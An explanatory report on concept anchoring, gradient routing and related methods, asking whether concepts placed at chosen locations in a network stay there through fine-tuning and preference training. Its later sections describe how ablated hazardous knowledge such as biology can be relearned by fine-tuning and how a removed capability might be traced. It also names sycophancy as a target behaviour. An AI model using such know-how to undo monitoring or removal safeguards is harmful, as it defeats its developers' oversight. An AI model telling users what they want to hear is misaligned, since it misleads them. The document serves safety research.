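# Whether concepts placed at chosen locations in a neural network stay there through fine-tuning and preference training

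## Concept locations and the stages of training

Concept placement is a family of methods for training a neural network so that a particular concept, such as a colour, a topic or a hazardous field of knowledge, ends up at a location the developers chose in advance. The location may be a direction in the space of numbers the network computes, or a set of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Developers who know the location can later watch for the concept there, suppress it or delete it. But most language models go through several more rounds of training before release, and each round changes the parameters again. This may move the concept, and a safeguard that depends on the old location can then fail.

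### Activations and concept directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers to compute a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input. Activations vary with the input, even though the model's parameters are fixed after training.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Researchers call this total the residual stream and, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains, treat it as the main pathway for a model's internal representation, which makes it the natural place to look for concepts. Each token position has its own stream, which is a list of numbers. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026),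 has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared channel that each component takes as input and adds its result to. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to all later layers unless some component cancels it. Information can also pass a layer unprocessed.

A concept direction is the line in activation space along which examples with a concept differ from examples without it. The standard method is to average the activations for each group, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to length one.

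A classifier that reads a concept from activations is usually called a probe. This example builds about the simplest possible one. Suppose an activation held only three numbers and the concept was "this text is about the sea". Two texts about the sea have activations (5, 2, 4) and (3, 0, 6), which average to (4, 1, 5). Two texts on other subjects have activations (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which average to (1, 1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 0, 4). Its length is the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5, so the direction of length one is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new text is scored by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. The sea average scores 2.4 + 0 + 4 = 6.4 and the other average scores 1.4. A cut-off halfway between them, at 3.9, sorts new texts into the two groups.

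The arithmetic is the same in real models, but the lists are longer. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses one set of prompts that elicit a feature and another set that do not, records the activation at the last token of the user's turn, and obtains one direction for each layer. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) pick, for each concept, the layer where the two groups are easiest to separate. A concept's direction can rotate considerably between the early and late layers of a single, unchanging model, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes, so a location in the residual stream has to specify a layer as well as a direction. Some concepts need a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line. The days of the week, for instance, can form a circle.

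### The usual order of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full modern training sequence for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: pretraining in three phases, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced. The settings listed in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) show the same for the earlier OLMo 2, where preference training started from the final fine-tuned model and reinforcement learning from the final preference-trained model.

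Pretraining starts from random parameters and adjusts all of them so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token in a large body of text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion more of selected material such as mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion more to train it on long documents.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), SFT uses the same loss (the quantity that training reduces) as pretraining, except that developers usually count only the answer's tokens. SFT can change every parameter, but commercial fine-tuning services generally use LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains only small added matrices. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged, but the activations can still shift because the added matrices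 contribute to them.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training then adjusts the language model's parameters so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. Either method can update all the parameters or only a LoRA add-on.

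In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates several answers to a problem and a program checks them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. A correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. RLVR can change the same parameters as preference training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) uses "form, taste and judgement" as shorthand for the three stages after pretraining.

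Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, β · Σ P log(P/Q), which grows as the model's output probabilities P move away from a frozen reference model's probabilities Q. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is common in RLHF, but Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it from their long RLVR runs.

All of these objectives score the model's outputs. In their ordinary form, none includes a term for where a concept is located inside the model. Even the KL penalty compares output probabilities, not activations. If developers use an extra loss term to place a concept and then omit that term from later training, nothing in the new objective directly keeps the concept in place. It might still stay there because the rest of the network has come to depend on it or because the updates are small.

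The later stages are much shorter than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, including pretraining's later phases, took roughly 47 days, and everything after it took 9 days. The learning rate can also be lower. Lambert gives a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining OLMo 2 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its SFT. These differences don't determine how far a given direction will move, because a small change in the parameters may mostly affect one concept.

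The order of the stages also varies. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a short round of SFT, a large run of reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT and then a mixed round of reinforcement learning. Some recipes from 2026 train separate specialist models for different domains, then train a single student model on its own outputs with all the specialists guiding it. So a concept placed during pretraining may go through the same kind of later training twice, or through a kind that did not exist when the developers placed it.

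### Why choose the location in advance

After ordinary training, researchers can already find many concepts whose locations nobody chose. They collect contrasting examples and compute a direction from them. This search can go wrong because the examples may differ in some second respect, or the concept may share its direction with others. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, argue for choosing a concept's location before training, so that developers can design interventions around it and skip the search.

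Developers can place a concept in two main ways. Anchoring adds a loss term that pulls labelled examples towards a chosen direction. Routing confines what the network learns from certain data to a chosen set of parameters. With either method, knowing the concept's location has three uses.

In the first use, monitoring, a developer can score each activation along the known direction, as in the three-number example, and flag the inputs that score high. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tests this use by training a simple classifier on scores along directions from steering and fine-tuning methods.

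Suppression changes activations while the model runs, without changing the parameters. It subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the concept direction. The sea average (4, 1, 5) scores 6.4, so suppression subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.84, 0, 5.12) and leaves (0.16, 1, −0.12), which scores zero. Developers can turn suppression off at any time.

Removal is meant to be permanent. Developers ablate (set to zero) the parameters that write to the chosen location or take input from it, and can then release the model without them. Mistaking the location is more serious here than in the other two uses, because a developer who releases the weights after ablating the wrong parameters cannot recall the copies.

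### Five fates of a placed concept

Suppose developers placed the sea concept at (0.6, 0, 0.8) in one layer, so that the averages for texts about the sea and for other texts were 5 apart along that direction. The model then went through later training. For simplicity, we assume the average for other texts stayed at (1, 1, 1).

The concept may *stay*, meaning that the difference between the averages is still (3, 0, 4) and the later layers still depend on it. The old cut-off then sorts texts as before, and suppression and ablation work as well as they did when the concept was placed.

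It may *turn*, so that the difference points along a new line in the same layer. Suppose it becomes (0, 3, 4). The two averages are as far apart as before, but the gap along the old direction is only 3.2. The average sea text now scores 4.6 instead of 6.4, not far above the cut-off of 3.9, so a monitor that uses the old direction would mostly work but miss weaker examples. Suppression would mostly fail, because subtracting the old direction leaves a gap of about 3.84 between the averages, more than three quarters of the original, and later layers may be able to use what remains.

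If the concept *weakens*, the difference between the averages still points in the chosen direction but is smaller. With a difference of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the average sea text scores 2.4 and the old monitor misses it. Suppression still removes the whole difference, and a new cut-off at 1.9 would repair the monitor, provided individual texts do not scatter too widely around their averages. A developer cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model has lost some of its knowledge of the sea or now encodes the same knowledge in smaller numbers.

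The concept may also *move* to another layer or to parameters outside the chosen set. Texts about the sea then score about the same at the old location as texts about anything else, which a developer could mistake for proof that the model no longer has the concept. Ablating the old location would leave the knowledge in place and could damage an unrelated ability that now depends on those parameters.

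Finally, the concept may remain at its address while the rest of the network *stops using it*. The difference is still (3, 0, 4), so every score is unchanged, but the model's answers now depend on a second copy of the information somewhere else. Monitoring still works for the time being, but suppression changes only the activation, not the answers. Reading the activation at that address would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to intervene there and watch the model's behaviour. Fraser and Wielopolski raise a related worry that, in transformers, information might bypass an anchored location through the residual connections.

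Mixtures are possible, and a concept might turn a little, weaken a little and leave a partial copy in another layer.

There is little evidence on what happens to placed concepts in later training. Fraser and Wielopolski tested anchoring on small networks that reconstruct colours and left transformers to future work, and no published experiment appears to have followed a deliberately placed direction through preference training. Emergent directions have been studied more, partly because anyone with access to a model's activations can compute one. Releases such as Olmo 3 also include a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, so researchers can compare the same concept before and after a stage. It is uncertain how well such findings apply to placed concepts. A placed direction might be more fragile than an emergent one, because the extra loss term that held it in position is no longer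 there. It might also be more stable, if the rest of the network formed around it from the start of training.

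## Placing a concept at a chosen direction

Sparse Concept Anchoring is the most direct method so far for giving a concept a direction chosen in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski train a network on its ordinary task and add terms to the loss, one of which pulls labelled examples of the concept towards an anchor. The method is called "sparse" because fewer than one training example in a thousand has a label.

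### The terms of the loss

The test network is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. An encoder turns the colour into an activation z of four or five numbers, and a decoder turns z back into a colour. The task loss is the squared difference between the original colour and the reconstruction.

Between the encoder and the decoder, the network divides each activation by its own length, ẑ = z / ‖z‖, so all activations lie on a sphere and can differ only in direction. If v is a direction of length one, the product ẑ·v (the same multiply-and-add score as in the sea example) is the cosine of the angle between ẑ and v. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This normalisation is part of the architecture, so it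 still applies whatever loss later training uses.

The separation term spreads activations over the sphere. Without it, they tend to crowd into small regions, where it is hard to act on one colour without affecting its neighbours. The term averages (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over every pair of examples in a training batch. Because the exponent is large, only very close pairs matter. A pair with cosine 0.99 contributes about 0.37, and a pair with cosine 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003. An earlier version pushed points apart in straight lines, which drove them off the sphere while another term pulled them back. *Side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, a post about the project's early experiments, reports that the combined loss then reached nearly 10,000 with only six colours in the data, compared with about 1 at the start of training without that repulsion.

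The anchor term is 1 − ẑ·v, where v is the chosen direction, and it applies only to examples labelled with the concept. It is 0 when the activation points along v, 1 when it is at right angles to v and 2 when it points the opposite way. In the earlier example, the average sea text, (4, 1, 5), has a cosine of 0.99 with v, so its anchor term would be about 0.01. When the concept turned, the average became (1, 4, 5), which lowers the cosine to 0.71 and raises the anchor term to 0.29. Training with this term would therefore push the concept back toward v.

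Some concepts, such as hue, need a plane instead of a line. For these, the subspace term sums the squares of all coordinates outside a chosen set. If the set is the first two coordinates, the activation (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) gets a penalty of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The term doesn't affect where in the plane an example ends up.

Both terms have a repulsive version. One is max(0, ẑ·v), which penalises any activation within 90 degrees of a direction. The other penalises any use of the coordinates in the chosen set by summing their squares. Neither needs labels, and applying them to every example keeps a region clear for the concept that will occupy it.

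The total loss is a weighted sum:

total = task loss + λ_sep × separation + Σ λ_c × (term for concept c)

Each λ sets the strength of its term, and a pull towards an anchor or subspace counts only for labelled examples.

### Red in a colour autoencoder

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment, each from a different random start. The training colours came from a grid of 512. A run took about 1,500 steps and processed 96,064 samples, of which an average of 83 were labelled "red".

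The labels were deliberately unreliable, to imitate what a developer might get from automated labelling of web text. Pure red received the label 8% of the time. An orange with full red and half green would receive it about 0.8% of the time, according to the formula in the paper's appendix. Whether a given colour had the label could change from one batch to the next.

The first design had four latent coordinates, with red anchored at (1, 0, 0, 0). About 108 more labels pulled vivid colours into the plane of the first two coordinates, where the colours formed a wheel. All 60 runs produced the intended arrangement. The wheel made the plots easier to read but was not needed to place red. In *Experiment 2.5*, a notebook from the project, a network trained with only the red anchor still put red at (1, 0, 0, 0), while the other hues settled in no obvious order.

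The table shows the rise in reconstruction error after suppressing red and after ablating the weights for red's coordinate. Before either intervention, the error was 0.00 for every colour listed.

| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Ablation, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
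| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An error of 0.28 is about what we would expect from a decoder with no information about red. A decoder that always output middle grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would have an error of 0.25 on pure red.

The side effects on related colours were also predictable. Subtracting the red component shifts an activation by an amount equal to its cosine with the anchor, so if the decoder is roughly linear over small distances, the squared error should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. This relationship explained 99% of the variation in error in the network used for the table, and 95% on average across the 60 runs. Fraser and Wielopolski chose that network partly because its interventions were the most selective, so the average better indicates what a developer would get from a single run.

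In the first design, ablation damaged cyan as much as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and nothing in the loss stopped the network from representing it on the negative half of the red axis. Ablation sets the weights to zero, which removes both halves of the axis. Suppression spared cyan because it acts only on activations with a positive cosine, as the full formula in the appendix shows.

The second design therefore had five coordinates and two repulsion terms. One term pushed every example off the red coordinate, and the other pushed every example away from the point opposite red. Ablation then removed red and left cyan intact. The error of 0.34 is close to the one-third that a randomly chosen colour would give. This is expected because the network rescales what remains of the activation to length one, and the result may point in any direction.

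The arrangement was less dependable than in the first design. Across the 60 runs, similarity to red accounted for 86% of the variation in error after ablation, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The errors followed the cube of the similarity instead of its square, and Fraser and Wielopolski offer only a hypothesis about why. According to updates on the project's Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, Fraser has since found that the variation between runs goes away if the ablation sends the removed concept to a defined target.

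Ablation also worked on a whole plane. When vivid colours were confined to two coordinates, setting those coordinates' weights to zero raised the error for the listed hues by 0.16 to 0.33 and left black, grey and white at 0.00. But Fraser and Wielopolski warn that even after a clean ablation, inputs of the removed kind might produce unusually small activations before normalisation, which someone trying to recover the capability could look for.

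### What held red in place

During training, the anchor term pulled the activations of labelled examples toward the anchor. The term's slope is the sine of the angle between an activation and the anchor, so the pull is zero at the anchor and grows with the angle up to 90 degrees. Setting the term's weight to zero removes the pull at every angle.

Only the anchor and subspace terms of the loss refer to particular coordinates, so once they are removed, the rest of the loss doesn't keep red on the first coordinate. Suppose the encoder rotated every activation by the same angle and the decoder's first layer applied the opposite rotation. The reconstructed colours would be the same as before, so the task loss would not change. The separation term would not change either, because it depends only on the angles between pairs of activations.

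The task loss would still partly hold red in place. If the encoder moved red while the decoder stayed the same, the colours would come out wrong and the loss would push red back. But the loss wouldn't resist a gradual change in which the encoder and decoder moved together.

Switching off the repulsion terms also risks letting other colours move onto red's coordinate, even if red stays exactly where it was. A monitor might then raise false alarms, and ablation would damage those colours the way it damaged cyan.

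The training schedules give a little evidence about how well a concept stays in place when the terms that put it there weaken. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find constant weights that worked, so they varied the strength of each term during training. In the first design, the anchor's pull was strongest in the middle of the run and then relaxed, while the separation weight faded to almost nothing over the second half. In the second design, the term that cleared the red coordinate fell to near zero at step 750, halfway through. At the end of the run, red was still at its anchor, and the coordinate was still clear enough for ablation to be selective in most networks. The learning rate was high throughout this period, so tiny updates alone don't explain the stability. But the network was still training on the same colours and task, and the anchor term, though weaker, may still have been active.

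The paper reports no later training of an anchored model in its main text or appendices. One appendix mentions relaxing the anchor "to allow fine-tuning on the primary objective", but that fine-tuning is the last part of the same 1,500-step run.

The closest thing to a test is an early experiment in *Side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*. The network first trained on the three primary and three secondary colours. Once their positions had settled, an anchor term began penalising any drift, and training continued with the remaining hues, then with variations in brightness and saturation. About a quarter of the runs ended in a "crumpled" arrangement, with colours out of order. Introducing new colours abruptly also severely distorted the space, unless the new samples had a low weight or the learning rate was low.

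These failures are only partly relevant to later training. The crumpling began in the first phase, before the anchor was turned on, and the post attributes it to strong connections that form early in training and are hard to change. Training on all the colours from the start avoided it. The damage from abrupt new data is more relevant, since it occurred even though an anchor was holding the key colours. However, the post doesn't report how far those colours themselves moved.

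*Side quests* points out that RLHF narrows a model from all of language to a preferred subset, whereas the colour experiment expanded from a few examples to many. Preference training may plausibly cause less disruption for that reason, but nobody has tested this on an anchored network. SFT on a new domain could be closer to the colour experiment.

### Anchoring in a transformer

All the information in the autoencoder has to pass through four or five numbers. A transformer has a much wider residual stream at every layer and token position, so it can represent the concept in many more places. Fraser is now testing whether anchoring works in transformers. The plan and code are in the GitHub repository *SCA2*, under Fraser's username, z0u.

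The test model has four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, normalised to length one as in the autoencoder. It learns to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple", with 216 colours in its vocabulary. The project started in July 2026, and a Manifund update about a month later describes six experiments, each with hypotheses fixed before the run.

In the first experiment, red became readable at the anchor in the residual stream, but the whole colour space moved towards the anchor with it. Fraser tried to fix this by repelling all samples from the anchor and by limiting the anchor's pull to the first colour in the equation. Both remedies helped, and the second helped more. But the second is unrealistic for ordinary text, where a label might mark a passage as involving deception without marking which words express it.

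A later experiment removed this requirement. The label again applied to a whole equation, and the loss used a soft minimum over token positions, which pulls hardest on the position already closest to the anchor. This was enough to direct the pull to the red token, even when red could be either of the two colours being mixed. Accuracy on the mixing task was essentially the same as without an anchor.

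The last of the six experiments tested which parts of the recipe were necessary. A constant anchor weight worked as well as a varying one, and half the training epochs could be removed. The repulsion schedule was necessary, because constant repulsion with the same total strength lost the grading in which reddish colours align partly with the anchor and other colours hardly at all. The final arrangement therefore depended on when a term was active as well as on its total strength. This makes it harder to predict the effect of further training without any of the terms.

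These experiments show that red can be read at the chosen direction, but not yet that the model uses it there. At the time of the update, Fraser had not tried suppressing or ablating the anchored concept in a transformer, so it was still unknown whether information could bypass the anchor through the residual connections.

Fraser also trained a model without anchors on colour names and on hexadecimal colour codes such as "#f00", but never used both in one equation. The model learned separate internal representations for the two vocabularies. A variant trained with mixed equations learned to combine them, but its representations stayed separate. "Red" may therefore have two locations in one model, and an anchor whose labels cover only one of them could leave the other unaffected. The proposal's main argument against searching for concepts after training is that the search may miss fragments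 like these. Anchoring avoids the problem only if the labels, or the way the model generalises from them, bring all the fragments to the anchor.

The next steps are to anchor an operation, such as addition, instead of a colour, and to test suppression. Fraser wants to know whether suppression can stop the model from completing equations about red while leaving it able to judge whether a given equation is true. This would be a toy version of a model that recognises a harmful behaviour but cannot produce it.

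The next step is to train a small language model from scratch, starting with sentiment, formality and refusal. The final step is to add anchors to an existing open-weights model by fine-tuning. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the leading candidate for a safety-relevant target. Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and recommended the project to a funder, thinks it should spend more time on small language models, even if that means giving up the final step.

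The planned fine-tuning would add an anchor to a model that lacks one. None of the listed steps tests whether the concept stays in place when an anchored model is trained further without its anchor term.

### Concept whitening and concept bottlenecks

Two older methods resemble anchoring, and both were first used on image classifiers. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening in 2020. It replaces batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, with a layer that also removes the correlations between coordinates. Whitened activations have the same spread in every direction, so they stay whitened when rotated, and the layer uses a rotation that aligns individual axes with chosen concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski say that concept whitening does not reduce performance, and that it needs a set of representative examples for each concept, which they consider moderate supervision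 compared with their own sparse labels.

Concept whitening thus uses the rotation that anchoring has to prevent. It also leaves the trained network with an explicit layer that aligns the axes, whereas anchoring leaves only ordinary weights. Later training could still change the inputs to that layer.

A concept bottleneck model is stricter because its answer depends only on a layer that has one unit for each named concept. A bird classifier might first estimate "white belly" and "forked tail", then use those estimates to predict the species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that the part that estimates the concepts is usually an ordinary neural network, often a pretrained one that has been fine-tuned. The part that combines them is usually a simple weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributed.

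A bottleneck assigns each concept to a fixed unit, but later training can change what that unit represents. A unit may not match its label even before then. Fraser and Wielopolski cite earlier work in which the units of a bottleneck model didn't correspond to meaningful features of the input. Most bottleneck models also need a label for every concept on every training example. Newer versions get these labels from a vision-language model instead of from experts, which is cheaper, but the quality of the labels then depends on that model.

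Some language models now have a concept layer too, though how much it reduces their performance varies. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) sent the next-word predictions of a Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) through a concept layer and compared this model with a matched one without the layer. The model with the concept layer was slightly better at predicting auxiliary verbs such as "has", but clearly worse at choosing the main verb, and worse overall. Changing the concept values changed its predictions, so the model was using the layer. But many concept units were active at once, which makes the layer harder to interpret than one where a few concepts explain each prediction.

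*Concept Layers* (2025) added such a layer to existing language models and tested whether components built for the original models still worked. A classifier trained on the original model's output lost a little accuracy when given the modified model's output, but mostly gave the same answers as before. So inserting a concept layer can leave the rest of the model's representations mostly undisturbed. Like a frozen-probe test for movement, the experiment kept the classifier fixed while the model changed, but the change was the added layer rather than further training.

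The largest example is Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter interpretable model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs describes a way to amplify or suppress chosen concepts while the model runs, and claims this can replace thousands of safety training examples. If that worked well enough, developers could skip some of the later training that might move a concept. The release could not show how later training affects the concepts. It included a base model without the training code, and Guide Labs told users to "stay tuned" for an instruction-tuned version.

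There is more evidence about later training for small classifiers. In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) trained a bottleneck model for images in successive phases, each with new classes and no access to the old images. Each phase added new concepts to the layer, and training on them could have changed what the old units responded to. To prevent this without the old images, the method first records how the old units respond to the new images, then adds a loss term that penalises departures from those responses while the enlarged layer trains.

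In one example, the concepts that counted in favour of the class "tree swallow" stayed in place as later phases added concepts that counted against it. Javadi and colleagues conclude that a model can keep understandable concepts through incremental learning without much loss of accuracy. But their result depends on the loss term, which holds the units' responses steady, and on freezing the network that supplies the image features after the first phase, so that only the layers on top of it change. Ordinary later training of a language model has neither protection.

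*Tree of Concepts* (Cho and Li, 2026) uses rules to fix the meanings of concepts in medical records. A shallow decision tree defines the concepts in terms of the raw data, and a neural network learns to predict them. Later updates change the network but not the rules. A rule might be "blood pressure above 140", which a developer can apply to any new record to check whether the corresponding unit still gives the right answer, so drift is easy to detect and correct. No such simple rule exists for deception or for hazardous knowledge of biology.

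No published test appears to have followed a language model's concept layer through SFT or preference training. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) offers only indirect evidence, about whether a concept objective still makes a difference after later training. It took language models trained with and without a concept objective and gave them all the same contrastive fine-tuning, which teaches a model to place similar sentences close together. Afterwards, the best and worst models in the reported comparisons were never much more than one point apart on sentence-similarity tests scored out of 100. These models had neither a concept layer nor an anchor, and similar scores don't show whether their internal codes had converged.

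## Routing knowledge into chosen parameters, and what later fine-tuning does to it

Unlike anchoring, routing usually fixes only which parameters hold a concept, not the concept's direction. Researchers have tried it on much larger models, with up to 5 billion parameters, and have fine-tuned many of them afterwards. But in the main tests they deleted the chosen parameters before fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether the knowledge would have stayed there.

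### Gradient routing

For each training example, backpropagation works backwards from the loss to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimiser then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. By default, every example can change every parameter.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict this. In ordinary backpropagation, the derivative of the loss L with respect to an intermediate value v is a sum over all the values u that v feeds into:

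∂L/∂v = Σ (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which the developer can set differently for each example. If every α is 1, this is normal training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that term's path, so the example does not train the parameters behind it unless its gradient reaches them another way. The weights apply only during the backward pass, so the model still uses all its parameters to make predictions.

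One gradient routing experiment placed a direction in a language model with 303 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text. Wherever the next token was " California", the researchers blocked the gradient to every coordinate of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, they compared that coordinate with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. "California" matched best, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also near the top, although only " California" had been routed. Adding a number to the first coordinate steered the model towards writing about California. Fine-tuning this model without routing and then checking the first coordinate again would directly test whether a placed direction stays, and would take little compute.

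Researchers have so far used routing mainly to remove knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed tokens typical of those stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the damage with a few training steps on other stories. They then retrained the model on 64 of the tree stories to see how much of the removed knowledge came back.

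When every tree story was labelled, data filtering, which means training a new model without those stories, gave the best protection. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage routing had done, routing did no better than RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of the unwanted material. When some of the tree stories were unlabelled, routing did better than both.

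They also tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons also mattered for general text. Thirty-two steps of fine-tuning on web text reversed most of the damage. After another 20 steps on two biology documents, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text. This suggests that some of the removal lasted, although fine-tuning on two documents is a very weak attempt to restore the knowledge.

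### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every transformer layer, it reserves one attention head (which moves information between token positions) and some MLP neurons (which process each position separately) for the target knowledge. The earlier method blocked gradients at activations, which disturbed the training of all the parameters that gradients reach through those activations, and still let target examples update some shared weights. On target examples, SGTM computes the whole gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for every parameter that isn't reserved. For example, if the target knowledge is biology and a biology passage gives a gradient of 0.4 for a reserved parameter and −0.2 for another parameter, SGTM keeps the 0.4 and replaces the −0.2 with 0.

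The training data fall into three groups, which update different parameters:

| Training data | Prediction step | Gradient step | Updates designated parameters? | Updates other parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target knowledge | Normal | Gradients for other parameters set to zero | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as other knowledge | Designated parameters set to zero | Normal | No | Yes |

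The training in the last row teaches the model to work without the designated parameters, so ablating them later does less damage. The middle row is for text the developer is unsure about.

The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Of the remaining articles, 90% went into the unlabelled group and 10% into the group labelled as other knowledge. The designated parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

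After training, Shilov and colleagues ablated the designated parameters and tested relearning by fine-tuning all the model's parameters on half biology and half other text, until the model's biology loss matched that of a model trained normally on all the data. They ran the same test on models produced by other methods, including weak filtering, which leaves only the biology articles out of the training data, and strict filtering, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and earth science.

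| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak data filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict data filtering | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, ablating the parameters was about as good as never having trained on biology, and undoing it took seven times as much text as undoing RMU. SGTM produced a slightly weaker model overall, though, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, chosen to match SGTM's loss on general text. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as weak filtering. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they interpret as a sign that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

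Shilov and colleagues report in their appendix that, before ablation, the default SGTM model was only about as good at biology as a normal model trained with 15% of the compute, because so few parameters had been free to learn from the labelled articles. The relearning test therefore started from a model that had never learned much biology. When they loosened the masking and enlarged the designated set, the compute equivalent before ablation rose to 70%, and ablation reduced it to 12%. This version would better test whether knowledge stays in place, because it has more knowledge to move, but the relearning figures in the table come from the default version.

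### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted a single model whose hazardous knowledge a developer could switch on for vetted users and off for everyone else. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules beside the MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive field. The output of a layer is

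h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large core MLP and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 or 0 and switches its module on or off. The core's switch, m₁, is always 1. With four modules, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) adds the first module's output to the core's and leaves the other three out.

During training, the label on each batch determines which modules are switched on, and modules that are off are not updated. A virology batch runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core and other shared parameters only with a probability that Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread, p_as. A batch of general text always updates the core. With probability p_cr, the core robustness, it also switches on and updates one random module, which trains the core to work with modules on or off. In the main experiment,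 p_as was 0.5 and p_cr was 0.2.

SGTM never updates the shared parameters on labelled biology text, whereas GRAM at these settings updates them on virology text half the time. GRAM's shared parameters can therefore learn things from that text that are useful across fields, but some virology can also end up outside its module.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of a normal model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. Their first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had a module. After switching modules off, they fine-tuned the model for 75 steps on 128 samples from each removed topic.

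| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered model scores 0.78 on topics it never saw, because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. The filtered model is therefore the useful baseline, and GRAM matches it before and after fine-tuning. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give uncertain predictions on the unwanted topics, lost nearly all its effect after fine-tuning. LoRA's low scores are less impressive than they look, because that model also did worse on general stories (0.84, against 0.94 for GRAM).

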